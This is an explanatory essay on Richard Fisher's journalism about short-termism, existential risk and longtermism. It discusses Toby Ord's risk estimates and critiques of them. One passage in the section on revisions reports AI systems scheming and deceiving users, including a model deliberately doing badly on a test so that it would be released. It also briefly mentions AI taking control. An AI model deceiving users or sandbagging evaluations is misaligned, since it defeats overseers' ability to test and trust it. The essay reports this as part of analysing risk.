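# Richard Fisher on existential risk and advanced AI

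## Who is Richard Fisher, and what has he written about threats to humanity?

Richard Fisher is a British science journalist and editor who writes mainly about how people think about long stretches of time. He is a senior editor at Aeon, an online magazine of long essays on science, philosophy and culture, and the author of *The Long View* (2023), a book about the dangers of short-term thinking. He is not a risk researcher, and much of his work on threats to humanity consists of explaining other people's research or commissioning essays from the researchers. A small part of that work is about AI.

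The field he reports on distinguishes existential risks from global catastrophic risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of a worldwide disaster from which humanity might still recover. Researchers disagree on the threshold for a global catastrophe. One proposal is ten million deaths, and another is the death of a tenth of the world's population.

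Nuclear war shows the difference between the two terms. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a research review by Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh, cites a study in which more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, because smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail. Another team of modellers expects less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors much less able to cope with any other threat. Nuclear war is therefore a global catastrophic risk, but an existential one only if the survivors never recover.

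Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters give existential risk special weight because extinction would also prevent any later generations from existing. The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in *The Precipice* (2020).

Fisher covered science well before he took up this subject. According to the guest biography in FUTURES Podcast's *The Long View w/ Richard Fisher* (2023), he was a news editor and a features editor at New Scientist, then held several posts at the BBC, where as a managing editor he led the features teams of BBC.com. He was a managing editor in 2019, when he launched a season of essays on the long-term future. He spent the 2019–20 academic year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a fellow of the Knight Science Journalism Program, which quotes him as saying that "we haven't worked out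 how much sacrifice we are willing to bear" for future generations. He gave climate change as an example of a problem that demands such sacrifice.

In an article for the Intergenerational Foundation, a British think tank, Fisher wrote that *The Long View* grew out of his research at MIT and the birth of his daughter, Grace, who will be 86 when the twenty-second century arrives. By September 2023 he was writing and commissioning for BBC Future, the BBC's international site for features on science, technology and health. He has since moved to Aeon. He is also an honorary professor at University College London, where he teaches science journalism to postgraduates.

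### What his work can show about his views

Richard Fisher is a journalist whose work on threats to humanity includes his own arguments, his reporting of other people's ideas, and essays he commissioned or edited. Some of these are better evidence of what he thinks than others.

The best evidence of Fisher's views is the work in which he makes his own arguments, including *The Long View* and his 2019 essay "The perils of short-termism: Civilisation's greatest threat". Both are about how societies treat time. They show that he regards short-termism, the habit of giving the present too much weight against the future, as a serious danger. Fisher doesn't say in either whether he fears a pandemic more than a nuclear war, and other sources may not settle this.

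Fisher's views are harder to infer from his reporting. When he explains a philosopher's probability estimate or a volcanologist's proposal, he has judged it worth his readers' time. The experts he picks and the objections he includes may also reveal something about his views, but none of this shows that he agrees with the ideas he covers. For example, writing an article that asks whether people should interfere with volcanoes doesn't mean he supports doing so.

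The work Fisher has commissioned is the weakest evidence of his beliefs, though it is useful evidence of his interests. An editor chooses subjects and writers, but the writers make their own arguments. At Aeon, for instance, he edited "The rewards of ruin", in which Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, contends that the fall of past societies often had benefits for most of the people in them. Editing the essay does not show that Fisher shares this view.

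Fisher's brief as an editor also limits what he commissions. In *Richard Fisher*, his profile on Aeon's site, he tells prospective authors that he concentrates on the physical sciences, such as geology, cosmology and climate, and that he wants technology essays with a psychological, philosophical or historical angle. That brief would tend to produce many pieces on volcanoes and few on AI safety, whatever he thought about either subject.

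### His articles, danger by danger

None of Fisher's BBC articles was used as a source here. "Are we living at the 'hinge of history'?" (BBC Future, September 2020) was off limits. Searches for the others, including the short-termism essay, "Can nuclear war be morally justified?", "Should we geoengineer volcanoes?" and "The A-Z of AI", found only copies on other websites, which were not opened. The articles' titles and dates can show which subjects he chose, but not how he handled them.

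The best guide to those choices is the list of writing on Fisher's own website. It has nineteen entries, seventeen of them for the BBC, and no dates. The list is selective. He names New Scientist, the New York Times and The Observer among the places that have published him but lists nothing from any of them, and he leaves out both the September 2020 article and the one on the morality of nuclear war. So a subject's absence from the list is only weak evidence that he has not written about it.

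Fisher's most relevant piece on nuclear weapons is "Can nuclear war be morally justified?" (BBC Future, August 2020). It is unclear from the title, which is an ethical question, whether he also discussed how likely such a war is or how many people would survive it. "The atomic bomb marker inside your body" (BBC, undated) is about a physical trace of the bomb, so it is closer to his interest in deep time than to the study of risk.

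Climate change and slower forms of environmental harm come up more often. The undated BBC pieces include "The invisible impact of 'slow violence'", "Generational amnesia: The memory loss that harms the planet", "The environmental case for buying a coal mine" and "Why it's proving difficult to define the official dawn of the Anthropocene". Slow violence is damage that builds up so gradually, and so far from view, that few people recognise it as violence. Generational amnesia is the tendency of each generation to accept as normal the depleted natural world it grew up with. Both ideas concern harm that people fail to notice because it happens slowly, which helps to explain their appeal to a writer on short-termism. Fisher held a climate fellowship at Ohio University in 2022, and at Aeon he has edited an essay by David Farrier on whether to use genetic technology to save species from environmental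 change.

This is not the same as treating climate change as an existential risk, and researchers disagree about whether it is one. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low, while Kemp and his colleagues argue that scientists have neglected the worst cases. Fisher's titles do not show whether he agrees with either side.

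Fisher has covered volcanoes more than any other natural hazard. His article "Should we geoengineer volcanoes?" (BBC Future, 2023) drew on a paper by Mike Cassidy, Lara Mani and Anders Sandberg about the ethics of intervening in volcanic systems, according to a 2023 notice of the same title from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Fisher later edited Cassidy's Aeon essay "When sleeping volcanoes wake", on how to prepare for an eruption large enough to cause a global disaster. He has also written "Naples sits on volcanic monsters - and one of them could consume the city" (BBC, undated) and presented a BBC film on the same subject.

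These dangers vary widely in scale, from the fate of one city in the Naples article to a global catastrophe in Cassidy's essay. Neither would necessarily involve extinction, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could cause it.

Fisher's list includes nothing on pandemics, although engineered diseases are among the dangers that existential risk researchers discuss most. This is only weak evidence that he has not written about pandemics, since the list is selective and no separate search was made for such articles.

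AI appears in one title, "The A-Z of AI: 30 terms you need to understand artificial intelligence" (BBC, undated on his list), a glossary for general readers. At Aeon, he edited Deepak Varuvel Dennison's "Holes in the web", an essay about human knowledge that is missing from the internet and therefore from generative AI. It criticises gaps in what present systems know, a very different concern from the fear that a future system might escape human control. Reletter's directory entry for his newsletter, *The Long View*, shows five recent titles out of 27. None is about AI, and their subjects are book publishing, an accident that disrupted his sense of time, the traps of long-term thinking, a slowly growing pyramid in Germany, and places to encounter deep time.

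Several of Fisher's pieces appear to deal with humanity's prospects as a whole rather than a single danger. Besides the 2019 essay on short-termism, he lists "Humanity is stuck in short-term thinking. Here's how we escape" (MIT Technology Review) and "Existential hope" (Big Think), whose subtitle links deep time to making a better future. Both are undated. Going by the titles, these pieces focus more on outlook than on particular weapons or technologies.

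### The "Deep Civilisation" season

The largest project Fisher has commissioned on the subject is "Deep Civilisation", a season of essays that BBC Future began publishing in 2019. The Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, reported at the launch that the editors' aim was to "stand back from the daily news cycle" and look at what matters across many generations. Fisher wrote the opening essay, on the perils of short-termism. It begins with his daughter, who might live to see 2100, then surveys people and projects that try to get the public thinking about longer spans of time, including the foundation's own clock, designed to run for 10,000 years.

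He wrote only that one. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, credited Fisher with commissioning the series and listed fourteen essays on his blog, the last of them his own. Grouped by subject, they are:

| Subject | Essay | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse and catastrophe | Are we on the road to civilisation collapse? | Luke Kemp |
| | Why catastrophes can change the course of humanity | Seth Baum |
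| | The greatest long-term threats facing humanity | Anders Sandberg |
| Short-termism and politics | The perils of short-termism: civilization's greatest threat | Richard Fisher |
| | Why we need to reinvent democracy for the long-term | Roman Krznaric |
| Ethics and religion | Deep ethics: the long-term quest to decide right from wrong | Simon Beard |
| | How and why did religion evolve? | Brandon Ambrosino |
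| Technology and prediction | Technology in deep time: how it evolves alongside us | Tom Chatfield |
| | The simple rule that can help you predict the future | Tom Chatfield |
| Life and intelligence | Why the 'post-natural' age could be strange and beautiful | Lauren Holt |
| | Strange evolution: the weird future of life on Earth | Mico Tatalovic |
| | Has humanity reached 'peak intelligence'? | David Robson |
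| Culture and building | How art and culture can help us rethink time | Ella Saltmarshe and Beatrice Pembroke |
| | How to build something that lasts 10,000 years | Alexander Rose |

Five of the authors worked at institutes devoted to existential or global catastrophic risk: Kemp, Beard and Holt at the Cambridge centre, Baum at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States, and Sandberg at Oxford. Fisher knew that research community by 2019 and thought its members deserved a general audience's attention. But only three of the season's fourteen titles are directly about collapse, catastrophe or threats, and he placed those essays alongside others on religion, art, evolution and democratic reform.

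None of the titles mentions AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Sandberg's essay on long-term threats is the most likely to compare such dangers, but any ranking in it would be Sandberg's, not Fisher's.

In 2019, BBC Future took the same theme to the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales. *BBC Future at Hay Festival* (2019), an announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes a panel on society's short-termism with the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded the centre; Sophie Howe, the future generations commissioner for Wales; and the philosopher Krznaric. The announcement gave climate change, poverty and the overuse of antibiotics as examples of problems.

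## Why does Fisher treat short-term thinking as a danger in itself?

Fisher thinks short-termism is dangerous because it stops people from dealing with other dangers in time. In *A scientist's opinion* (2020), an interview with Rina Tsubaki, he said that climate change, pandemics, biodiversity collapse and antibiotic resistance "can only be solved with a longer-term mindset".

In an extract from *The Long View* on the website Big Think, Fisher writes that humanity could either destroy itself by failing to think long term or flourish for millions of years. Short-termism is dangerous because it makes people less likely to prepare for direct threats such as viruses and volcanoes. This could support the claim, in the episode summary from FUTURES Podcast, that short-termism is the greatest threat to civilisation. If it is a main reason why people neglect many hazards, changing it might do more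 good than tackling any one of them.

### What makes a society time-blinkered

In a time-blinkered society, short-termism is so embedded that people do not notice it. Fisher's definition, which the futures writer Andrew Curry quotes in Resilience's *A lexicon of time* (2023), is "unwitting, invisible short-termism". For example, ministers who knowingly put off repairing a dam are short-termist, but a government is time-blinkered if nobody in it thinks to ask what harm the delay might do. Fisher believes people need to identify the causes of this blindness before they can take a longer view.

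Fisher thinks people are capable of long-term thinking. In *How to do mental time travel*, a guide for the magazine Psyche, he explains that they can picture both their own past and the deep future, an ability that some psychologists believe helped the species to thrive. But several biases discourage people from using it. Present bias is the tendency to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. Salience bias leads people to plan around whatever is most noticeable and urgent. People also tend to think of time as if it were space, so the future seems vague, like a place over the horizon. In *We human beings are just flashes of sunlight on a pond* (2023), Fisher told Alina Ivan that this is why he avoids the words "far" and "distant" when he talks about the future.

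These biases are presumably very old, so they can't explain why people today would be more short-sighted than their ancestors. Fisher looks to history for an explanation. He told Tsubaki that people in the Middle Ages often saw time as a cycle of seasons and rulers. In the 1700s some European intellectuals began to imagine life centuries ahead, which the historian Lucian Hölscher calls the "discovery of the future", but this did not last. Long projects did not always depend on imagining the distant future. Medieval craftsmen worked on cathedrals they would not live to see finished, as the publisher Hachette notes in its summary of the book. Cathedrals are not a representative sample of medieval behaviour, though, because short-lived projects leave fewer traces.

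Fisher argues that modern societies have added "temporal stresses", pressures that draw people's attention to the present. His main economic example is quarterly reporting, which requires company leaders to account for their results every three months and which he traces to the New York Stock Exchange in the 1920s. He told Ivan that leaders who report this way are less likely to invest in research and infrastructure. In politics he blames populism, and *Science writer Richard Fisher's case for taking a long-term view* (2023), a review in New Zealand Listener, adds election cycles. Rolling news and social media supply a constant stream of things that seem urgent.

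It is unclear which of these causes matters most. Fisher told Ivan that there is "no simple answer", since some people blame late twentieth-century capitalism and others blame technology. He lists plausible causes but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

AI may be one cause of short-term thinking. In an April 2026 interview for Neuroscience Of's *The Psychology of Connecting to Deep Time*, Fisher worried that AI and the speeding up of culture could gradually weaken people's ability to think deeply, like a muscle they no longer use. His concern here is AI's effect on its users' minds rather than the loss of control over AI.

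### How short-term rewards lead people to neglect dangers

Fisher's clearest example of the process is what the sociologist Robert Jackall calls "milking a plant" in *Moral Mazes* (1988), a study of corporate managers. As Fisher retells it in his Psyche guide, the board gives a factory's new manager steep short-term targets. The manager demands more from the workers and runs the machinery harder, so output rises and the factory meets its targets within months. The board is pleased, and the manager moves on to a better job. By then the best workers have left and the machines need expensive replacements, and the next manager has to deal with both problems.

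The manager in this story need not be foolish, because the reward comes before the damage is visible and the damage harms someone else. Antibiotic resistance, one of the problems on Fisher's list, works similarly. A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic may feel reassured today, but the resistant bacteria this encourages may harm a stranger years later.

Targets make this worse when they reward only what people can measure quickly. Fisher cites Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The board in Jackall's example measured output and took it as a sign of a healthy factory. Fisher also cites research by Focusing Capital on the Long Term, which encourages long-term investment, as evidence that organisations with long-term measures do better. This link may exist partly because successful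 companies find it easier to wait for results.

The news media are another example. Many newsrooms exist mainly to report the previous 24 hours, so a story that develops over decades rarely seems to belong in today's bulletin. Fisher told Tsubaki that they are "structurally unprepared" to cover climate change, and that one editor adding a climate story to the homepage will not solve the problem. He thinks they need to change how they work and give journalists incentives to write about the deep past and the future.

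Fisher says that people imagine possible futures by piecing together memories. If he is right, they have little to draw on when imagining a danger that nobody alive has experienced, and may give it less attention than a familiar but less serious one.

Fisher's explanation seems to fit slow dangers better than sudden ones. Nonzero's *The Case for Shorttermism*, a response to MacAskill's case for longtermism, raises the question of whether people must care about unborn generations to save the world. A severe pandemic or a nuclear war could kill people who are alive now, so self-interest should be enough to make them prepare. This is a good objection to the idea that people neglect such risks because they don't care about their descendants, but a weaker one to Fisher, because many of the pressures he describes operate over months. A government facing an election next year has little reason to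 spend money on a danger that may be five years away, even if most of its voters would suffer from it.

Short-termism still can't be the whole explanation. A country may spend too little on preventing pandemics because it pays the full cost of its efforts while the rest of the world shares the benefit. The leaders of an AI company might expect their technology to cause serious harm within a few years and build it anyway, because they believe a less careful competitor would otherwise build it first. Both could be thinking well ahead, but they would also need agreements with others, which long-term thinking doesn't guarantee.

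### Doomism and existential hope

Doomism is the belief that catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does. Fisher sometimes meets it when he talks about the deep future and someone replies that "we'll all be gone". In the Big Think extract, he treats this attitude as another way of being stuck in the present, because it leaves people apathetic, helpless or angry. He also says it makes the long view awkward to discuss, because anyone who raises it can seem too optimistic or indifferent to today's problems.

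Fisher accepts that there are severe dangers ahead, but he would rather act on the belief that he can do something, and he sees avoiding catastrophe as a collective effort across generations. This practical argument gives people a reason to act as if they could prevent a catastrophe, without showing that they can. Someone who thought extinction likely this century could accept this argument, as long as they believed people's choices could change the odds. So we can't infer from Fisher's rejection of doomism how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

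Fisher adds that most of the scholars he has met who study the end of the world are not doomist. They believe a long-term perspective is necessary to avoid disaster, and the prospect of a flourishing future often motivates them. This is only weak evidence against doomism, since people who think nothing can help are unlikely to make a career of studying how to prevent catastrophe. But it suggests that people can think about the worst outcomes every day without giving up.

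Fisher's alternative is existential hope, a term he takes from other long-term thinkers for the idea that radical changes for the better are possible if people commit to bringing them about. He describes it as the opposite of existential catastrophe and says it involves preparing so that people don't miss opportunities for a better world. He attributes the difficulty of picturing such changes to the "end of history" illusion, in which people accept that they have changed a great deal since childhood but expect to stay much as they are now. He thinks whole societies may make the same mistake.

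Fisher hopes for a "deep civilization" in which businesses follow ethical and sustainable goals, politicians support policies that benefit people in every period as well as their own voters, and citizens see themselves as links in a chain of generations. He says humanity is not ready for this yet. He mostly lists ways in which people would behave better, and the extract contains little about the laws or incentives that would make them do so.

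In this civilization, journalists would provide "temporal context and depth, rather than outrage and noise". Fisher has tried to work this way himself, and told Ivan that he looks for ways to write and commission journalism about longer-term trends. He once went back to a BBC News page from ten years earlier and asked how many of its stories had turned out to matter. He also wants people to hear about slow improvements, such as the fall in global poverty, which daily news tends to miss. A journalist who followed this advice would report on both worsening dangers and progress against them.

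It is less clear that hope leads people to act. Reviewers have praised the book's effect on their mood, but their praise is not evidence about what readers did next. The New Zealand Listener reviewer calls it "a welcome antidote to doomism", and Charles Foster of the Literary Review calls it "an antidote to despair", a line reproduced on Fisher's website.

The experiments in Fisher's Psyche guide come closer, though they don't test hope. In one, the psychologist Hal Hershfield found that people set aside more money for retirement after seeing pictures of their faces edited to look older. In another, researchers gave two groups the same data about the global effects of climate change. One group also saw the story of a woman in 2105 with sunburn and an itchy rash from swimming in a polluted sea. People in that group were more likely to pick up brochures about environmental harm as they left.

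These results support Fisher's view that people care more about the future when they can picture someone living in it. But the woman's story was bleak, so in that experiment a vivid warning prompted action without the promise of a better world. Taking a brochure is also a very small step. Hope might still help people keep going over many years, which a short experiment would not detect, or it might make them complacent. Fisher guards against complacency by making hope conditional on effort.

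### How long-mindedness differs from longtermism

Fisher uses "long-mindedness" to mean a broad habit of long-term thinking that draws on many traditions. He used to call this being "long-termist", and his newsletter was originally *The Long-termist's Field Guide*. According to Curry, he changed terms because people had come to associate the older one with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

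He has also compiled a glossary called "Long-terminology", because he thinks people are less likely to think about the long term if they lack words for it. According to the Long Now Foundation, his entry on "long" includes "Longtermism (Oxford style)" alongside other ideas such as the *longue durée*, a historians' term for slow changes that underlie day-to-day events. Longtermist philosophy is therefore one kind of long-term thinking among several.

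Fisher's long-mindedness differs from longtermism mainly in how it explains why the future matters. In his article for the Intergenerational Foundation, he describes longtermists as quantitative thinkers who worry about the sheer number of people not yet born and want to maximise their well-being. He writes that long-mindedness should rest on people's relationships with one another today and with their predecessors. His examples include Zoroastrians who keep a sacred flame burning and followers of Shinto who have rebuilt the Jingu shrine repeatedly for more than 1,300 years. People can join in such practices without calculating anything about future populations.

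The two approaches also place different demands on people. Fisher says the greatest legacy he could leave is choice, so that later generations can decide their own future. This resembles the concern with existential risk, since extinction would remove every choice. But Fisher also worries about losses far smaller than human extinction, including the extinction of other species. He also leaves room for "present-mindedness", which means deliberately concentrating on the present in a crisis or simply enjoying life. He told Ivan he had needed this while writing the book, when his son was stillborn.

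None of this makes Fisher an opponent of longtermism. He quotes Ord approvingly in the Big Think extract, and his Psyche guide directs readers to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) so they can decide for themselves. Curry says Fisher's March 2023 essay for Vox takes effective altruists "to task", but the passages Curry quotes are milder. In them, Fisher suggests that setting present needs against future ones may help explain the controversy over longtermism, then reports the critics' complaint that longtermism would put trillions of hypothetical people ahead of the eight billion alive today.

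In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) makes a harsher version of this complaint, arguing that longtermism "diverts attention from current misery" and leaves harmful social and economic structures unexamined. She thinks it has attracted money and influence because it is compatible with the arrangements that brought the world close to catastrophe. Another critic, a former longtermist writing in the New Statesman, distinguishes longtermism from long-term thinking, as Fisher does, and calls for more long-term thinking because climate change could affect the next 400 generations.

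Crary's point about economic structures applies less to Fisher, who blames short-term thinking on quarterly reporting and other features of capitalism. His criticism is fairly moderate, though. The *Book Review* from the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, calls his argument compelling.

Fisher answers the concern about present suffering in the Vox essay by saying that caring about later generations "needn't mean prioritizing the future above all". He has found that a longer view can give people perspective and energy in a crisis. It may also help people alive now more directly, since cutting pollution or preparing for pandemics benefits them as well as their descendants.

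This works when the same action helps both groups. It doesn't settle how a government should divide a limited budget between, say, hospitals today and protection against a disaster that may never come. Longtermists at least offer a method for making that choice, even if critics dislike the results. In 2020 Fisher told Tsubaki that he was "still wrestling with" how far people are morally responsible for the harmful legacies they leave.

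## How does Fisher treat risk estimates, and how much weight does he give AI?

A government that has to choose between helping people now and preventing a future disaster needs some idea of how likely the disaster is. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He puts the chance of one caused by unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, at 1 in 10, higher than for any other single danger.

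Fisher quotes Ord on how good the future could be, but he gives no probabilities in the Big Think extract from *The Long View* or in his 2020 interview with Tsubaki. He doesn't mention AI in either.

### Ord's estimates and what they mean

Robert Wiblin read out most of Ord's figures in a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020). They are:

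| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1 billion |
| Everything else | 1 in 30 or 1 in 20 (Wiblin's approximation) |
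| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

"Everything else" includes unforeseen dangers. Ord explained that his figures cover both human extinction and a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, although Wiblin introduced them as chances of extinction. Ord dates a catastrophe to when it becomes unavoidable, so if warming this century made a later collapse inevitable, he would count it as a catastrophe of this century.

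These numbers are Ord's degrees of belief, not measured frequencies. Astronomers can work out that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across hits the Earth in about one century out of every 1.5 million, but Ord still had to judge whether people could deflect it or survive on stored food. He called the figures "my own subjective estimates" and meant them to show only the rough size of each risk. He included them because he thought it would be "almost irresponsible" to call a danger serious for a whole book without telling readers whether he meant one in a million or one in ten.

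Ord has the most evidence about natural dangers, because humanity has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If these dangers had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. He concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. This argument doesn't help estimate the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than one century, or from AI systems more intelligent than people.

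Ord estimated the risk from AI by multiplying two judgements. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future, which gives 10%. Someone who accepted the 50% but put the chance of losing control at 2% would get 1%.

Ord's risk estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones, mainly because of human intention. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and it favours deadliness only when that helps them spread. A weapons programme or a murderous cult could design a germ to kill as many people as possible.

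Ord's overall estimate of 1 in 6 allows for people's efforts to reduce the danger. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance would be about 1 in 3 if humanity kept mostly ignoring these risks. He expected AI and biotechnology to cause some near misses that would persuade people to act.

### How the separate figures make 1 in 6

If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the chance of escaping each one, multiplied together. For the eight named dangers this is roughly:

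0.9 × 0.967 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.868

The risks from asteroids and exploding stars are too small to affect the result. The named dangers therefore carry a combined risk of about 13%. Adding 1 in 30 for everything else brings the total to about 16%, and adding 1 in 20 brings it to about 17.5%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, or 16.7%, is consistent with these totals.

The dangers are unlikely to be fully independent. A war between great powers could lead to the use of engineered diseases and push governments to build AI recklessly. If catastrophes tend to occur together, the separate estimates give a slightly lower total than they would if the dangers were independent, because more of the risk falls in the same possible futures.

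The total risk depends heavily on AI. Lowering the AI estimate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 would reduce the total to between 1 in 11 and 1 in 13. Removing nuclear war and climate change would barely change the total.

### Revisions and criticism

Ord did not publish new estimates when he reviewed the risks in early 2024, and he thought none had moved very far. He thought climate risk had fallen because scientists had become more confident that the most extreme warming was unlikely. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and a new nuclear arms race looked probable. He saw changes in both directions for pandemics and AI.

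Ord had called AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book" in *The Precipice*, but he told the interviewer in Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) that it was "certainly less speculative now". Leaders of the top AI companies had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. Researchers had also observed AI systems scheming, meaning knowingly pursuing a different goal from the user's and deceiving the user about it. In one case, a model deliberately did badly on a test because it had learned that a high score would stop the company from releasing it.

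Ord still thought that experts who considered the danger overblown deserved respect, and that making AI systems safe might be fairly easy. Better evidence can make a danger less speculative without making it more likely, since it may lower the estimated risk as well as raise it.

He also described four ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI system could take control, or a person could use one to seize power. AI could help someone make a biological weapon, or people could gradually lose wealth and influence to AI systems that do their jobs better. He didn't know which was the greatest risk. His 2020 estimate was for unaligned AI, so it doesn't clearly cover a dictator with an obedient system, and a virus designed with AI's help could also count as an engineered pandemic. AI is therefore harder to compare with other dangers than a single row in a table suggests.

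In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that Ord gives far too little support for his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Ord discusses laboratory leaks, the Soviet biological weapons programme and the growing number of people who can use biotechnology. Thorstad accepts most of these facts but doesn't think they add up to a serious chance of existential catastrophe. A report commissioned by the US government on research into more dangerous pathogens modelled at most 80 million deaths. The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists, but a weapons expert Thorstad quotes believes it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

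Ord also asks what will happen when a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve gas attacks in the 1990s, can create a global pandemic. Thorstad responds that "questions are not arguments". He thinks most experts doubt that the risk is anywhere near this high, so Ord needs an especially strong case.

A commenter on the essay replied that Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century. Amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023, and nobody can have direct evidence of that yet. This is a good answer to the complaint that the danger has little empirical support, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 1 in 30 and not 1 in 3,000. Ord never claimed to have proved the figure, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that his pages on each risk wouldn't force a reader to accept it.

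Thorstad's criticism matters a great deal for decisions about biological research but much less for the overall risk estimate. Lowering the figure for engineered pandemics to 1 in 3,000 would reduce the total only to about 1 in 7 or 1 in 8.

Ben Garfinkel, posting as bgarfinkel on a forum for effective altruists, notes that the risks people in this field worry about most tend to be the hardest to analyse. When someone first hears of a strange new danger, it can be reasonable to put the chance of disaster at something like 10%. Research can then rule out some of the worst possibilities, as when Ord found good evidence that greenhouse gases alone could not boil away the oceans. Part of the gap between AI and climate change in Ord's table may therefore reflect how little anyone knew about advanced AI in 2020.

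### What Fisher does with probabilities

Ord's estimates are easy to misreport. A journalist who uses the 1 in 6 has to explain that it is one philosopher's judgement, that it includes outcomes other than extinction, and that it assumes people will do something about the danger. Even Wiblin, who has known Ord for years, described the separate figures as chances of extinction.

In the Big Think extract, Fisher doesn't say how likely humanity is to destroy itself or to flourish for millions of years. He describes both as possible futures, but that doesn't mean he thinks they are equally likely.

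The passage Fisher takes from Ord is about joy, beauty and love, and how much better life could be. A writer arguing for existential hope would naturally choose it, so the choice doesn't show that he distrusts Ord's estimates. Fisher may discuss them elsewhere in *The Long View*, or in his October 2020 essay for MIT Technology Review, published seven months after *The Precipice*.

Ord doesn't think people need calculations to care about existential risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that researchers had often discussed it in a "nerdy" way, for example by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives. He thought they could persuade everyone by pointing out that a catastrophe would destroy every tradition people had tried to protect and prevent all the good they might do in future. Fisher writes about the future in a similar way, even though he describes longtermists as quantitative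 thinkers.

Fisher's rejection of doomism is also compatible with Ord's estimates. If people can halve a risk of 1 in 3, and might almost eliminate it, they have good reason to try. The argument would work just as well if the starting risk were 1 in 50. Fisher therefore doesn't need a precise estimate, which may be why he doesn't offer one in the extract.

### The weight Fisher gives AI

The best evidence is what Fisher himself has said about dangers. In a June 2020 interview with Tsubaki, he listed long-term problems that included climate change and pandemics, ending the list with "and so on". He also used the phrase "malignant heirlooms" for the harmful things people leave to their children, such as plastic in the oceans, emissions in the atmosphere and buried nuclear waste.

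AI is missing from both lists, but so is nuclear war. Two months later Fisher published an article on the morality of nuclear war, so he was interested in dangers he hadn't named. He was also speaking in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, when pandemics were a more obvious example for a journalist to choose than AI.

Fisher's worry that AI could weaken deep thinking, which he expressed to Neuroscience Of in April 2026, is more recent and more direct. He raises a related concern in the Big Think extract, where he hopes that technologists will learn to connect generations instead of encouraging "anger and division". Both concerns are about how technology affects the people who use it, and both are compatible with either fearing that an AI system will escape human control or thinking that fear is unfounded.

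"The A-Z of AI" shows that Fisher thought general readers needed to understand the technology. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) glossary and prompt library*, from the UK civil service's Government Analysis Function, lists it among useful glossaries. Its thirty entries could easily include terms from AI safety, but even an entry on extinction would be poor evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is, because a journalist can define a term such as "superintelligence" without believing that anyone will build one.

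Fisher's brief at Aeon covers technology from a psychological, philosophical or historical angle, which gives a rough idea of what interests him. A philosophical essay on whether people should hand important decisions to machines would fit, but a technical paper on AI safety would not. Only one of the twelve essays on his Aeon profile page, "Holes in the web", is about present-day AI. None is mainly about nuclear war or pandemics, so the selection doesn't show that he takes AI less seriously than either.

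In most of these cases, Fisher might not have mentioned AI even if he was worried about it, so his silence isn't good evidence that he was unworried. The Big Think extract is about hope, and he doesn't name nuclear war, pandemics or climate change in it either. *The Long View* came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, so he had presumably written most of it before AI became a major public concern. The "Deep Civilisation" season was even earlier, and essays on "threats" or "technology" could cover AI without naming it in their titles.

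### Comparing AI with other dangers

Ord's figure for AI is three times his figure for engineered pandemics and a hundred times his figures for nuclear war and climate change. No comparable ranking by Fisher has been found. His list for Tsubaki isn't comparable because it names problems that require long-term thinking, while Ord estimated the chances of catastrophes that would permanently end humanity's potential. Antibiotic resistance, for example, could kill a very large number of people and belong on Fisher's list, yet be unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.

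Some critics think longtermists have their priorities wrong. Scientific American's *'Longtermism' Movement Misses the Importance of War*, an opinion article about MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, argues that he worries too much about AI and too little about capitalism and militarism. Its author considers war the greatest threat to humanity in both the near and long term. War makes other problems worse, and the world spends more than $2 trillion a year preparing for it, money that could help prevent pandemics or reduce poverty.

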